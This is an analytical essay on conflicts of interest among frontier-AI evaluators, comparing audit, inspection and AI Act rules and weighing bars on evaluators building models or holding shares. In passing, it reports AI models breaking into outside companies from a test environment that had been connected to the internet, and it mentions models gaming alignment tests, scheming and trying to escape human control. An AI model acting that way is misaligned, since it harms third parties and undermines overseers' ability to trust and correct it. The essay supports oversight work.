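A similar rule could backfire in AI evaluation. If a METR researcher who had tested OpenAI's models took a senior post there, METR couldn't test the company's models for about a year. A listed company that loses its auditor this way can hire another accounting firm, but few organisations could replace METR. An AI company could also get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff. A rule that made the individual wait before taking the job would avoid this problem.

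### Safety inspectors and product certifiers

ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect things such as lifts and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition divides them into three types:

- Type A bodies are independent of everyone with an interest in the item. They and their staff may not take part in "the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance" of the items they inspect.
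- Type B bodies belong to a company and inspect only for that company. Their inspectors must be separate from the staff who do its other work.
- Type C bodies may both make and inspect an item and may sell inspections to others, but the same person may not do both jobs on the same item.

An AI company's internal safety testers resemble a type B body. An AI company that reviewed its competitors' models, as Elon Musk has proposed, would resemble type C. A type A body also may not share owners with a company that makes the items it inspects, unless those owners cannot influence the results. But the type A restrictions concern the items inspected, so they give little protection against an evaluator that builds a rival product.

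A literal reading of the word "use" might also disqualify METR from inspecting AI companies' models as a type A body, because METR uses those models in its own research. Evaluators need frontier models to help write and grade tests, so a rule for them would need to exempt this kind of use.

The standard allows type C bodies, but its classification shows customers and regulators how independent an inspector is, so they can insist on type A where the stakes are high. Lawmakers could treat AI evaluators the same way, for example by letting organisations that build models test released products while reserving embedded work for those that don't.

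The European Union's AI Act goes further in its rules for "notified bodies", organisations that governments approve to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company it assesses and of "any competitors of the provider". The body, its top management and its assessors may not be "directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems". The ban on development therefore covers all high-risk AI systems, not only those the body assesses. The article also restricts consulting. It does let a notified body use a system it has assessed if its operations require it, and evaluators would need a similar exemption.

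Few frontier evaluations fall under Article 31, because it concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as some medical devices and biometric systems, rather than tests of a general-purpose model like Claude. Article 43 of the act lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes an external assessment as compulsory for uses such as deciding on loans. Even in Europe, then, Article 31's strict separation of testers from makers applies to a small part of the market.

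Nuclear power has a comparably strict rule on investing. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluation resembles the work of resident inspectors, whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. The commission keeps a list of companies, including plant operators, whose shares its inspectors and their spouses and minor children may not own. An inspector at one company's plant can't invest in another operator on the list, a restriction that the rules for auditors lack. Because the companies are listed, inspectors don't have to work out which ones count as competitors.

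### Standards and proposals for frontier model evaluators

AEF-1, published in 2025, is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to set minimum conditions for its own field. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, so evaluators wrote the standard that readers use to judge them. They know what makes an evaluation go wrong, but they also have an interest in setting conditions they can meet.

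Much of AEF-1 concerns the evaluation itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators must at least be able to send the model open-ended prompts, with enough time and computing power to explore what it does. Evaluators must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

AEF-1 prohibits some conflicts of interest and requires evaluators to disclose others. The tested company may not control the evaluator, and payment may not depend on the results. The evaluator must disclose any stake held in it by a competitor of the tested company, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor, and any other relevant conflicts.

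AEF-1 allows evaluators to charge fees. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments, takes no money for others, and states in its public reports which it did. SecureBio has also added a rule that companies may not train on any part of its evaluations. It withholds the solutions to its private tasks and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't pick out particular tasks to improve on. It also keeps a set of tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees and checks whether models do worse on them, which could reveal that a company had trained on the rest.

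In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum called for stricter separation in an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for embedded evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies and have no "other significant commercial business with them". It also rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings.

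These conditions cover ties to any frontier AI company, including competitors of the one being tested. The letter appeared on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture's work with Claude looks like the kind of business the letter would rule out. Goodfire is a harder case, because the letter doesn't specify whether a minority shareholder like Anthropic "owns" an evaluator.

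The letter also asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including through funding that would continue after a harsh report. This addresses evaluators' dependence on the companies they test, which ownership rules largely miss. But the letter isn't binding, and its signatories signed as individuals. It also doesn't expressly forbid evaluators from owning shares in frontier AI companies. Its conditions don't mention evaluators training their own frontier models either, though doing so would contradict the letter's purpose.

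A longer proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), had come out in January. It argues for audits of a company's whole approach to safety and security, with four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits and helped found the AI Evaluator Forum.

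The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would impose cooling-off periods on people moving between auditors and industry in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

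The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier AI companies' own association, describes outside assessments as a way to add "robust methodological independence" where appropriate. This is narrower than financial independence, since an evaluator can choose its own methods while a frontier AI company owns part of it.

### What the law requires now

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for models that could pose systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The phrase alone doesn't make clear whether an evaluator may own shares in a competitor or build models of its own.

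The code also lets a company go without outside evaluators if it has searched early enough and failed to find qualified ones. A strict definition of independence could therefore reduce outside testing, because it might disqualify most of the few organisations with the necessary skills and so let companies use this exception more often.

A stricter rule applies when the European Commission orders an evaluation. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to carry it out, but they must meet the criteria for the scientific panel that advises it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) notes that those criteria include independence from industry. Article 68 requires independence from "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", not only the company being evaluated. An employee of Google could hardly qualify to evaluate OpenAI's model for the Commission.

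The phrase "any provider of AI systems" may be too broad. It covers small firms that sell AI products, and evaluators have begun to sell tools of their own. Apollo Research trains no frontier models, but its staff might not qualify if its monitoring tool counts as an AI system. A rule limited to companies that train frontier models would fit the problem better.

American states require less separation. Under the Illinois audit law, the developer hires the auditor. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and to summarise the assessors' involvement, but does not require them to hire any. At the federal level, companies have pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord, which has no legal force.

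Federal employees who test models at CAISI are bound by a criminal statute that forbids them to take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. The statute also covers the interests of an organisation where they serve as a director, and of anyone with whom they are negotiating a job. A CAISI researcher who was negotiating a job with Anthropic would normally have to stay out of evaluating that company's models, whereas METR let someone in job talks keep working on its assessment and disclosed the fact. Ethics regulations exempt diversified investment funds, so employees can keep ordinary pension savings.

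Elsewhere, governments often accept a company's assessment of itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Where governments did require independence, they had usually taken the requirement from financial or data protection rules. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, wants qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. Such a review protects the banks' customers but isn't meant to determine whether a frontier model is dangerous.

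### Five gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first essay on evaluators' ties to industry, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on December 3 with a list of five gaps in the standard. He complains that it runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy is about one page long.

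Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity helps fund. While he is testing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report and accepts. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts. The general clause should still require the brother to disclose them, but it works only if he recognises them as relevant and is honest.

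The employment question covers only jobs that evaluators hold at the time, which supports Bak-Coleman's criticism. The general clause doesn't reliably fill this gap, as METR's uneven disclosures showed. Requiring evaluators to declare jobs they held within a fixed past period, and any talks about future jobs, would close most of it.

He is also right that AEF-1's ban on control doesn't cover competitors, the loophole he pointed out in Goodfire's case. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write medical guidelines. They treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company's drug or device competes with one in the guideline, and people with such ties can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. The forum's September letter closes most of this gap.

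Better drafting could close part of the gap over family and friends. AEF-1's provisions on relatives' shares appear to cover only spouses, partners and dependants, which would leave out the sister in the example. Adding siblings, parents and housemates would be easy. Friendships are harder to define, and an evaluator may have to describe them in general terms, as METR does.

Bak-Coleman's fourth criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, and METR has described how that hope affected its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which could veto it. However, METR let each company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships influenced this decision and made it slower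 to contest redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims can be good practice, but its account shows that wanting to keep a company's goodwill can influence an evaluation even when the company has no right to approve the report. Better checklist questions would not remove this pressure, because AEF-1 sets conditions for one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues argue that independence also requires the means to repeat tests and continue the work over time. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

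The last gap is donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general clause might cover such a donor if the evaluator knew about the shares. A specific question about major donors' holdings would at least require the evaluator to ask those donors.

In its September letter, the forum calls AEF-1 one example of how to codify such conditions and adds that "far more work will be necessary". Some of that work concerns enforcement, since evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* proposes a European body that would approve evaluators and review them periodically. Either body could check an evaluator's checklist answers against its accounts and contracts.

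### Which rules forbid building or investing

Of the rules for frontier models, the EU's criteria for experts appointed by the Commission come closest to barring evaluators from building models, because they require independence from every developer. The other rules focus on an evaluator's ties to AI companies and don't expressly forbid the evaluator to become one.

| Rule | Building | Investing | Ties that need only disclosure |
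|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and related audit rules (binding) | Forbids designing financial systems for the audit client | Forbids shares in the audit client | Fees for permitted services |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A, 2012 edition (voluntary unless a law requires it) | Forbids making the items inspected | Forbids owning the items, and sharing influential owners with their maker | None central to the rule |
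| AI Act, Article 31 (binding on notified bodies) | Forbids developing any high-risk AI system | Requires independence from the provider and its competitors, without naming shares | None central to the rule |
| AI Act, Article 68 (binding on experts the Commission appoints) | Requires independence from every AI provider | Same requirement, without naming shares | None central to the rule |
| US nuclear inspectors' share rule (binding) | Concerns shares only | Forbids shares in any listed company | None central to the rule |
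| US conflict-of-interest statute (binding on CAISI staff) | Forbids testing that affects an outside employer's finances | Forbids testing that affects one's own shares, with exemptions | None central to the rule |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | No express ban in its conflict clauses | Forbids control by the tested company | A competitor's stake; staff who also work for a developer |
| AI Evaluator Forum's September letter (voluntary) | No express ban; rules out other significant business with frontier AI companies | Rules out ownership by frontier AI companies, but not shares in them | Other potential conflicts, which evaluators must also reduce |
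| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Calls for genuinely independent third parties | Calls for disclosure of financial relationships | Financial relationships |

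## The argument for a bar, premise by premise

Few existing rules expressly forbid an evaluator to train frontier models or buy shares in the companies that do, so supporters of a bar have to argue for something new. Their argument has five premises:

1. People rely on evaluators' findings.
2. Building frontier models, or owning part of a company that builds them, gives an evaluator a motive to distort its findings or misuse its access.
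3. Disclosure and recusal do not remove that motive.
4. Lawmakers or a standards body can draw a workable line and enforce it.
5. The gain in trust exceeds the cost.

The argument depends on all five premises. If disclosure and recusal were enough, for example, they would do the same job as a bar with less disruption. The premises may also hold for only some evaluators.

### Whether people rely on evaluators

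In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to report them. Anyone who wants a second source has to rely on an outside evaluator.

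Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, reject outside evaluation. They say that no company has ever had to delay or restrict a model because of an evaluator's findings. They also think companies should bear the burden of proving that a model is safe, whereas evaluation lets them keep building until an outsider shows that it is dangerous. They argue that until a law restricts dangerous models, evaluators mainly help companies with public relations and draw money and talent away from the effort to pass such a law.

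Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers can more easily restrict dangerous models if somebody already knows how to test them. Regulators would still need evaluators if the burden of proof moved to developers. Since 1962 American drug makers have had to show that a medicine works before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration still needs scientists to check their evidence.

The case for a bar requires only that people rely on evaluators, whether or not that is wise. The same campaigners complain that officials treat evaluators' silence about human extinction as a sign that the danger is not urgent. If officials are that trusting, a distorted report could do a great deal of harm.

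Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may just have learned to game them. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could therefore still be wrong.

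However, weak methods also make conflicts of interest matter more, because they leave more room for financial interests to influence how an evaluator reads the evidence. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra recommends, would help expose honest mistakes and bias. Companies will not allow this for their most sensitive information, so readers will still have to trust somebody's judgement.

### The motive to distort findings or misuse access

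Evaluators receive information that a competitor would want. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) used the scores of Anthropic's models on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire about the new model, and an interview with one of its staff. Another developer could use information like this to work out where Anthropic was ahead and where it was struggling. Curi reports that some people think Elon Musk's plan for companies to review each other's models is unlikely to happen because competition is so fierce.

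The more shares an evaluator owns in a company, the stronger the financial motive to avoid damaging it. Suppose a damaging report would reduce a company's share price by 5%. A researcher who kept $2 million of its shares from an earlier job would lose $100,000 by writing the report. A colleague with $2,000 of the same shares in a pension fund would lose $100. A bar on investing could exempt holdings as small as the colleague's and still be almost as effective.

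One objection is that nonprofit status and reputation already keep evaluators honest. A nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich, and an evaluator caught softening a report would struggle to find work again. METR's record supports this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR published its conclusion that the company's report did not adequately support that claim, and criticised the rigour of the analysis, even though it depended on Anthropic for access.

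But METR trains no frontier models, so its record can't show how it would treat Anthropic if the two were competitors. Nonprofits can also change. OpenAI began as one in 2015 and set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise the money that frontier models require. Reputation restrains only those who expect others to notice their misconduct. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had a lot to lose when it approved Enron's accounts. An AI evaluator has even less reason to expect detection, since few outsiders can repeat its tests.

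### What disclosure and recusal leave in place

Readers can learn from a disclosure that an evaluator has a motive to distort a report, but not whether it did so or by how much. If they learn that an evaluator owns shares in OpenAI, they still cannot work out how much more severe its report would otherwise have been. They may sensibly decide to ignore the report, in which case the public loses the evaluation.

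Recusal is more effective when the conflict belongs to one person than when it belongs to the whole organization. If a METR researcher's spouse joins a company's board, METR can assign that company's evaluation to someone else. If an evaluator trains its own frontier model, everyone on its staff has a conflict, because they all work for a competitor of the company being evaluated.

Supporters of milder rules could answer that internal barriers would keep evaluation and development separate. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest level limits access to a small group within the organisation. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. A developer with an evaluation unit could adopt the same rules.

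Such barriers can stop documents from circulating, but the same chief executive would still run both units and could cut the evaluators' budget after a report that embarrassed the company, or press them to be harder on a competitor. The premise is therefore sound for organisations that build or invest, but much weaker for individual employees whose conflicts involve only one company.

Milder rules would work better if someone else checked the evaluator's disclosures. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The accountants could check shareholdings and contracts but would find it harder to judge friendships.

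### Drawing and enforcing the line

Regulators could define a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, and an evaluator can list the shares it owns. Selling training tasks and helping to repair a company's training run are harder to classify, but regulators can settle most cases by asking who receives the work and who profits from it.

An evaluator could still comply by training a model slightly below the limit, but a model well behind the frontier gives its owner little reason to steal secrets or damage a competitor. A more serious problem is that developers keep getting more from the same computing power. A limit that works in 2026 could permit a very capable model a few years later, so a regulator would have to revise it often.

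Someone also has to enforce the rule. In July 2026, members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national requirements for frontier developers, including independent audits. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Freedman and Hadfield say the bill would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The licence could require these organizations to stay out of development. Until such a law exists, evaluators would have to adopt the rule voluntarily.

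### Making a promise to stay out credible

An evaluator can say today that it will never build frontier models and change its mind next year. Several devices would make that harder, but each has a way around it:

| Device | What it does | How an evaluator could evade it | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Writes the promise into the organisation's founding rules | Its board or shareholders vote to change the rules | Require an outside trustee's consent |
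| Limits on selling assets | Keep its tests, tools and records away from developers | It grants a licence instead of selling, or staff leave and rebuild the tests | Cover licences and successor companies |
| Published accounts | Show its shareholdings, large customers and computing costs | It holds shares or trains models through an affiliate | Include affiliates and have an outside accountant check |
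| Penalties | Make breaking the promise expensive | It pays the penalty from the profits, or closes with no money left | Have a third party hold the money in advance |
| Withdrawable licence | Ends its right to do certain evaluations | It gives up the licence when building becomes more profitable | Keep some restrictions in force after the licence ends |

An evaluator's staff could get around most of these measures by founding a new company. People who know the evaluator's methods could resign, raise money and start a business that isn't bound by the evaluator's promise, and the evaluator would not have broken it. The founders of Mechanize broke no such promise when they left Epoch AI to sell training material, but evaluators who had made one could leave in the same way.

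A stricter rule would treat a new company as the evaluator's successor if it had the same founders or owners, or many of the same staff. The successor might have to wait two years before training a frontier model or selling training material to a developer. A legislature would probably have to write this rule because California limits employment contracts. The rule should cover only senior staff and people who had seen a company's secrets, because including every junior researcher would discourage people from becoming evaluators.

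Charter clauses are useful mainly because they slow down a change and make it public. If an independent trustee has to agree to any amendment, the tested companies have time to remove the evaluator's access before the evaluator becomes a competitor. The trustee's consent is a weak safeguard if the trustee depends on the evaluator's board for reappointment.

Fines are less promising. If breaking the promise would earn an evaluator G, and the chance that somebody detects and proves the breach is p, then a fine F deters it only when

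p × F > G.

If an evaluator could gain $50 million by secretly selling its tasks for training, with an even chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. That is more than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026, and a fine that an evaluator couldn't pay wouldn't deter it. A takeover would be public, but it could involve far more money. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and a buyer with that much money could pay a large fine as part of the price.

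Companies can protect some of their secrets by contract, for example by requiring an evaluator to return or destroy their information before a competitor buys the evaluator. This doesn't erase what the staff remember, but it would keep the records from the buyer.

Losing a licence is a serious threat to an evaluator that wants to keep evaluating, but not to one that wants to become a developer. A licence also has little value if companies can use unlicensed evaluators instead. A regulator with only a few evaluators to choose from may hesitate to close one. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. Tiers would let a regulator stop an evaluator from doing embedded work while still allowing it to test released models.

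### Lost expertise and a smaller supply of evaluators

Building a frontier model is a good way to learn how one can go wrong. Someone who has run a large training run may notice that a company has left out an important record, or know how to bring out an ability that standard prompts miss. Apollo Research argues for outside assessments of training, but accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders could. A bar would stop evaluators from gaining this experience by building their own models.

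Apollo Research also argues that evaluators need skills that developers may lack, such as detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. This skill is not central to making a product, so one evaluator can gather the relevant specialists and use them at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified subjects, where the developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires a biologist at least as much as an engineer who has trained a model.

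Evaluators can also hire people who have helped build frontier models. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. But a bar would make evaluators depend more on such recruits, who may still hold shares in their former employer or feel loyal to it. Their knowledge also goes out of date as training methods change, so an evaluator needs either a steady supply of new recruits or enough access to keep learning.

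A bar could also shrink a field that the Frontier Model Forum calls relatively nascent. How much it would shrink depends on what the bar covers. A narrow bar on building would not exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or SecureBio, because none of them trains frontier models. It would mainly exclude the frontier companies' own safety teams, which could no longer serve as outside evaluators of competitors. These teams are highly skilled, but few companies would want to give a competitor's team deep access anyway.

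A bar on investing would be a greater burden than a bar on building. Epoch AI would have to sell its AI stocks or qualify for an exemption, and some staff would have to sell shares from earlier jobs. The burden would be much greater if the rule also covered donors with AI holdings, because several evaluators depend on those donors.

Freedman and Hadfield acknowledge that most frontier safety expertise is inside the AI companies, but they argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of what independent verification needs. They say the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards such verification. Freedman runs Fathom, an AI policy organisation, and the two are arguing for a particular bill, so their confidence deserves some caution. Still, a legal requirement for verification would give evaluators steadier work and a reason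 to train more people, who could replace those excluded by a narrow bar.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators who lack a skill could use subcontractors or form consortia. Such arrangements could also soften the effects of a bar. A specialist from a company that builds models could answer technical questions for an evaluator that doesn't build them, as long as the specialist didn't see competitors' secrets and the evaluator wrote the conclusions.

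### Whether a bar would earn enough trust

METR builds no frontier models, so it already meets the main demand of a bar. Yet in a September 2026 essay, published days after Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, Gyges answers "No" to the question of whether METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic. Hardly any of the essay's objections concern building models or owning shares.

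Gyges doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, could even record what Anthropic's thousands of staff are doing. Gyges also counts the free tokens METR receives as payment, since tokens are the main product the companies sell.

Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving. Besides the donors' stake in Anthropic, Gyges notes that Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits having no proof. None of this would breach a bar that covered only METR's own activities and investments.

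Gyges's objection to METR's lack of authority applies to any private evaluator whose access a company can withdraw. Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors badly misleading, because those supervisors work for the government and banks can't opt out of their oversight. Gyges adds that the best-known cases of industries regulating themselves are in entertainment, such as age ratings for films and video games, where nobody regularly warns that the product threatens human survival.

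METR's work offers evidence on both sides. It received no payment for assessing Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A bar on building and investing would not have changed that arrangement. One campaigner who opposes evaluation says insiders have described being unable to criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. METR's review in May shows that this isn't true of every evaluator, but nobody can count the criticisms that other evaluators chose not to publish.

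Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's powers, though its findings can still inform officials. But if people treated a bar as proof of independence, they might trust evaluators more than they should. Any label that comes with a bar should therefore list what the evaluator still receives from the company, such as access and computing power.

Supporters of a bar can reply that it is meant to address rivalry conflict and that other measures must deal with dependence. This is fair as long as they don't present the bar as a complete solution. For embedded evaluators, a bar on building has so few drawbacks today that even a modest gain in trust would justify it. The benefits of a bar on investing also outweigh its drawbacks if it exempts diversified funds and gives staff time to sell. The premise fails for a rule that excludes every donor with AI shares, because that rule could push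 evaluators to rely on company fees.

### Four rules applied to three evaluators

A legislature or standards body could choose among four rules:

- A full bar forbids an evaluator to build frontier models or own shares in any company that does.
- A bar on investing forbids only the shares.
- A bar limited to tested companies and their rivals forbids an evaluator to build models for those companies, compete with them or own shares in them.
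- Disclosure with recusal allows all of these ties, as long as the evaluator reports them and keeps people with conflicts off the work.

The table applies the rules to three kinds of evaluator. METR resembles the nonprofit, Accenture resembles the consultancy, and Goodfire resembles the start-up if Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire.

| Rule | Nonprofit with no company income | Start-up part-owned by a rival developer | Consultancy that deploys the tested company's models |
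|---|---|---|---|
| Full bar | Qualifies, but can never build frontier models | Qualifies despite the rival's stake, but must stop helping with training runs | Qualifies if it owns no shares in frontier AI companies |
| Bar on investing only | Qualifies, and could later build | Qualifies, and could help with training runs | Qualifies on the same condition, and could later build |
| Bar limited to tested companies and their rivals | Qualifies | Disqualified only if the rule also covers who owns the evaluator | Qualifies unless the rule also covers commercial ties |
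| Disclosure with recusal | Reports free tokens and staff ties, and replaces staff with conflicts | Reports the stake, but recusal can't remove it | Reports its consulting income and keeps consultants off the tests |

The full bar doesn't cover who owns an evaluator or what else the evaluator sells, so it would not disqualify any of the three, even though it sounds the strictest.

A bar only on investing would, oddly, let an evaluator own a frontier model but not a share in someone else's. Such a bar would keep experienced builders in the field, but it would also allow the conflict that most worries companies with secrets to protect.

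The bar limited to tested companies and their rivals is close to a full bar in practice, because the few companies that train frontier models all compete with one another. An evaluator of OpenAI's models could not train its own, because it would then be a rival. The main differences from a full bar are that an organisation that tested only small, specialised models could own shares in Google, and an evaluator could invest in a developer after its work had ended and a waiting period had passed. This rule is the best of the four if it covers ownership in both directions, because it would then apply to the start-up without restricting organisations that never see a frontier company's secrets.

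Disclosure with recusal suits the nonprofit best. Most of its remaining conflicts involve particular people, so it can usually assign someone else. A stricter rule on building would add only a guarantee that the nonprofit won't build frontier models later. The free tokens would remain a problem under all four rules.

The start-up could qualify under a two-way ownership rule if the rival sold its shares. It would be less convincing for the rival to keep the shares and give up its voting rights. Scale AI lost customers after Meta bought a large stake in it, even though the stake was non-voting. The start-up could also keep the rival as an investor and give companies private advice, while other organisations wrote the assessments the public relied on.

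To cover Accenture, the rule would need to limit an evaluator's other business with the company it tests, with a limit like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter. Accenture could not comply just by moving its testers to a separate office, because the same shareholders would still profit from the consulting. It could sell Faculty to an owner with no such business, but Faculty would then lose access to Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI.
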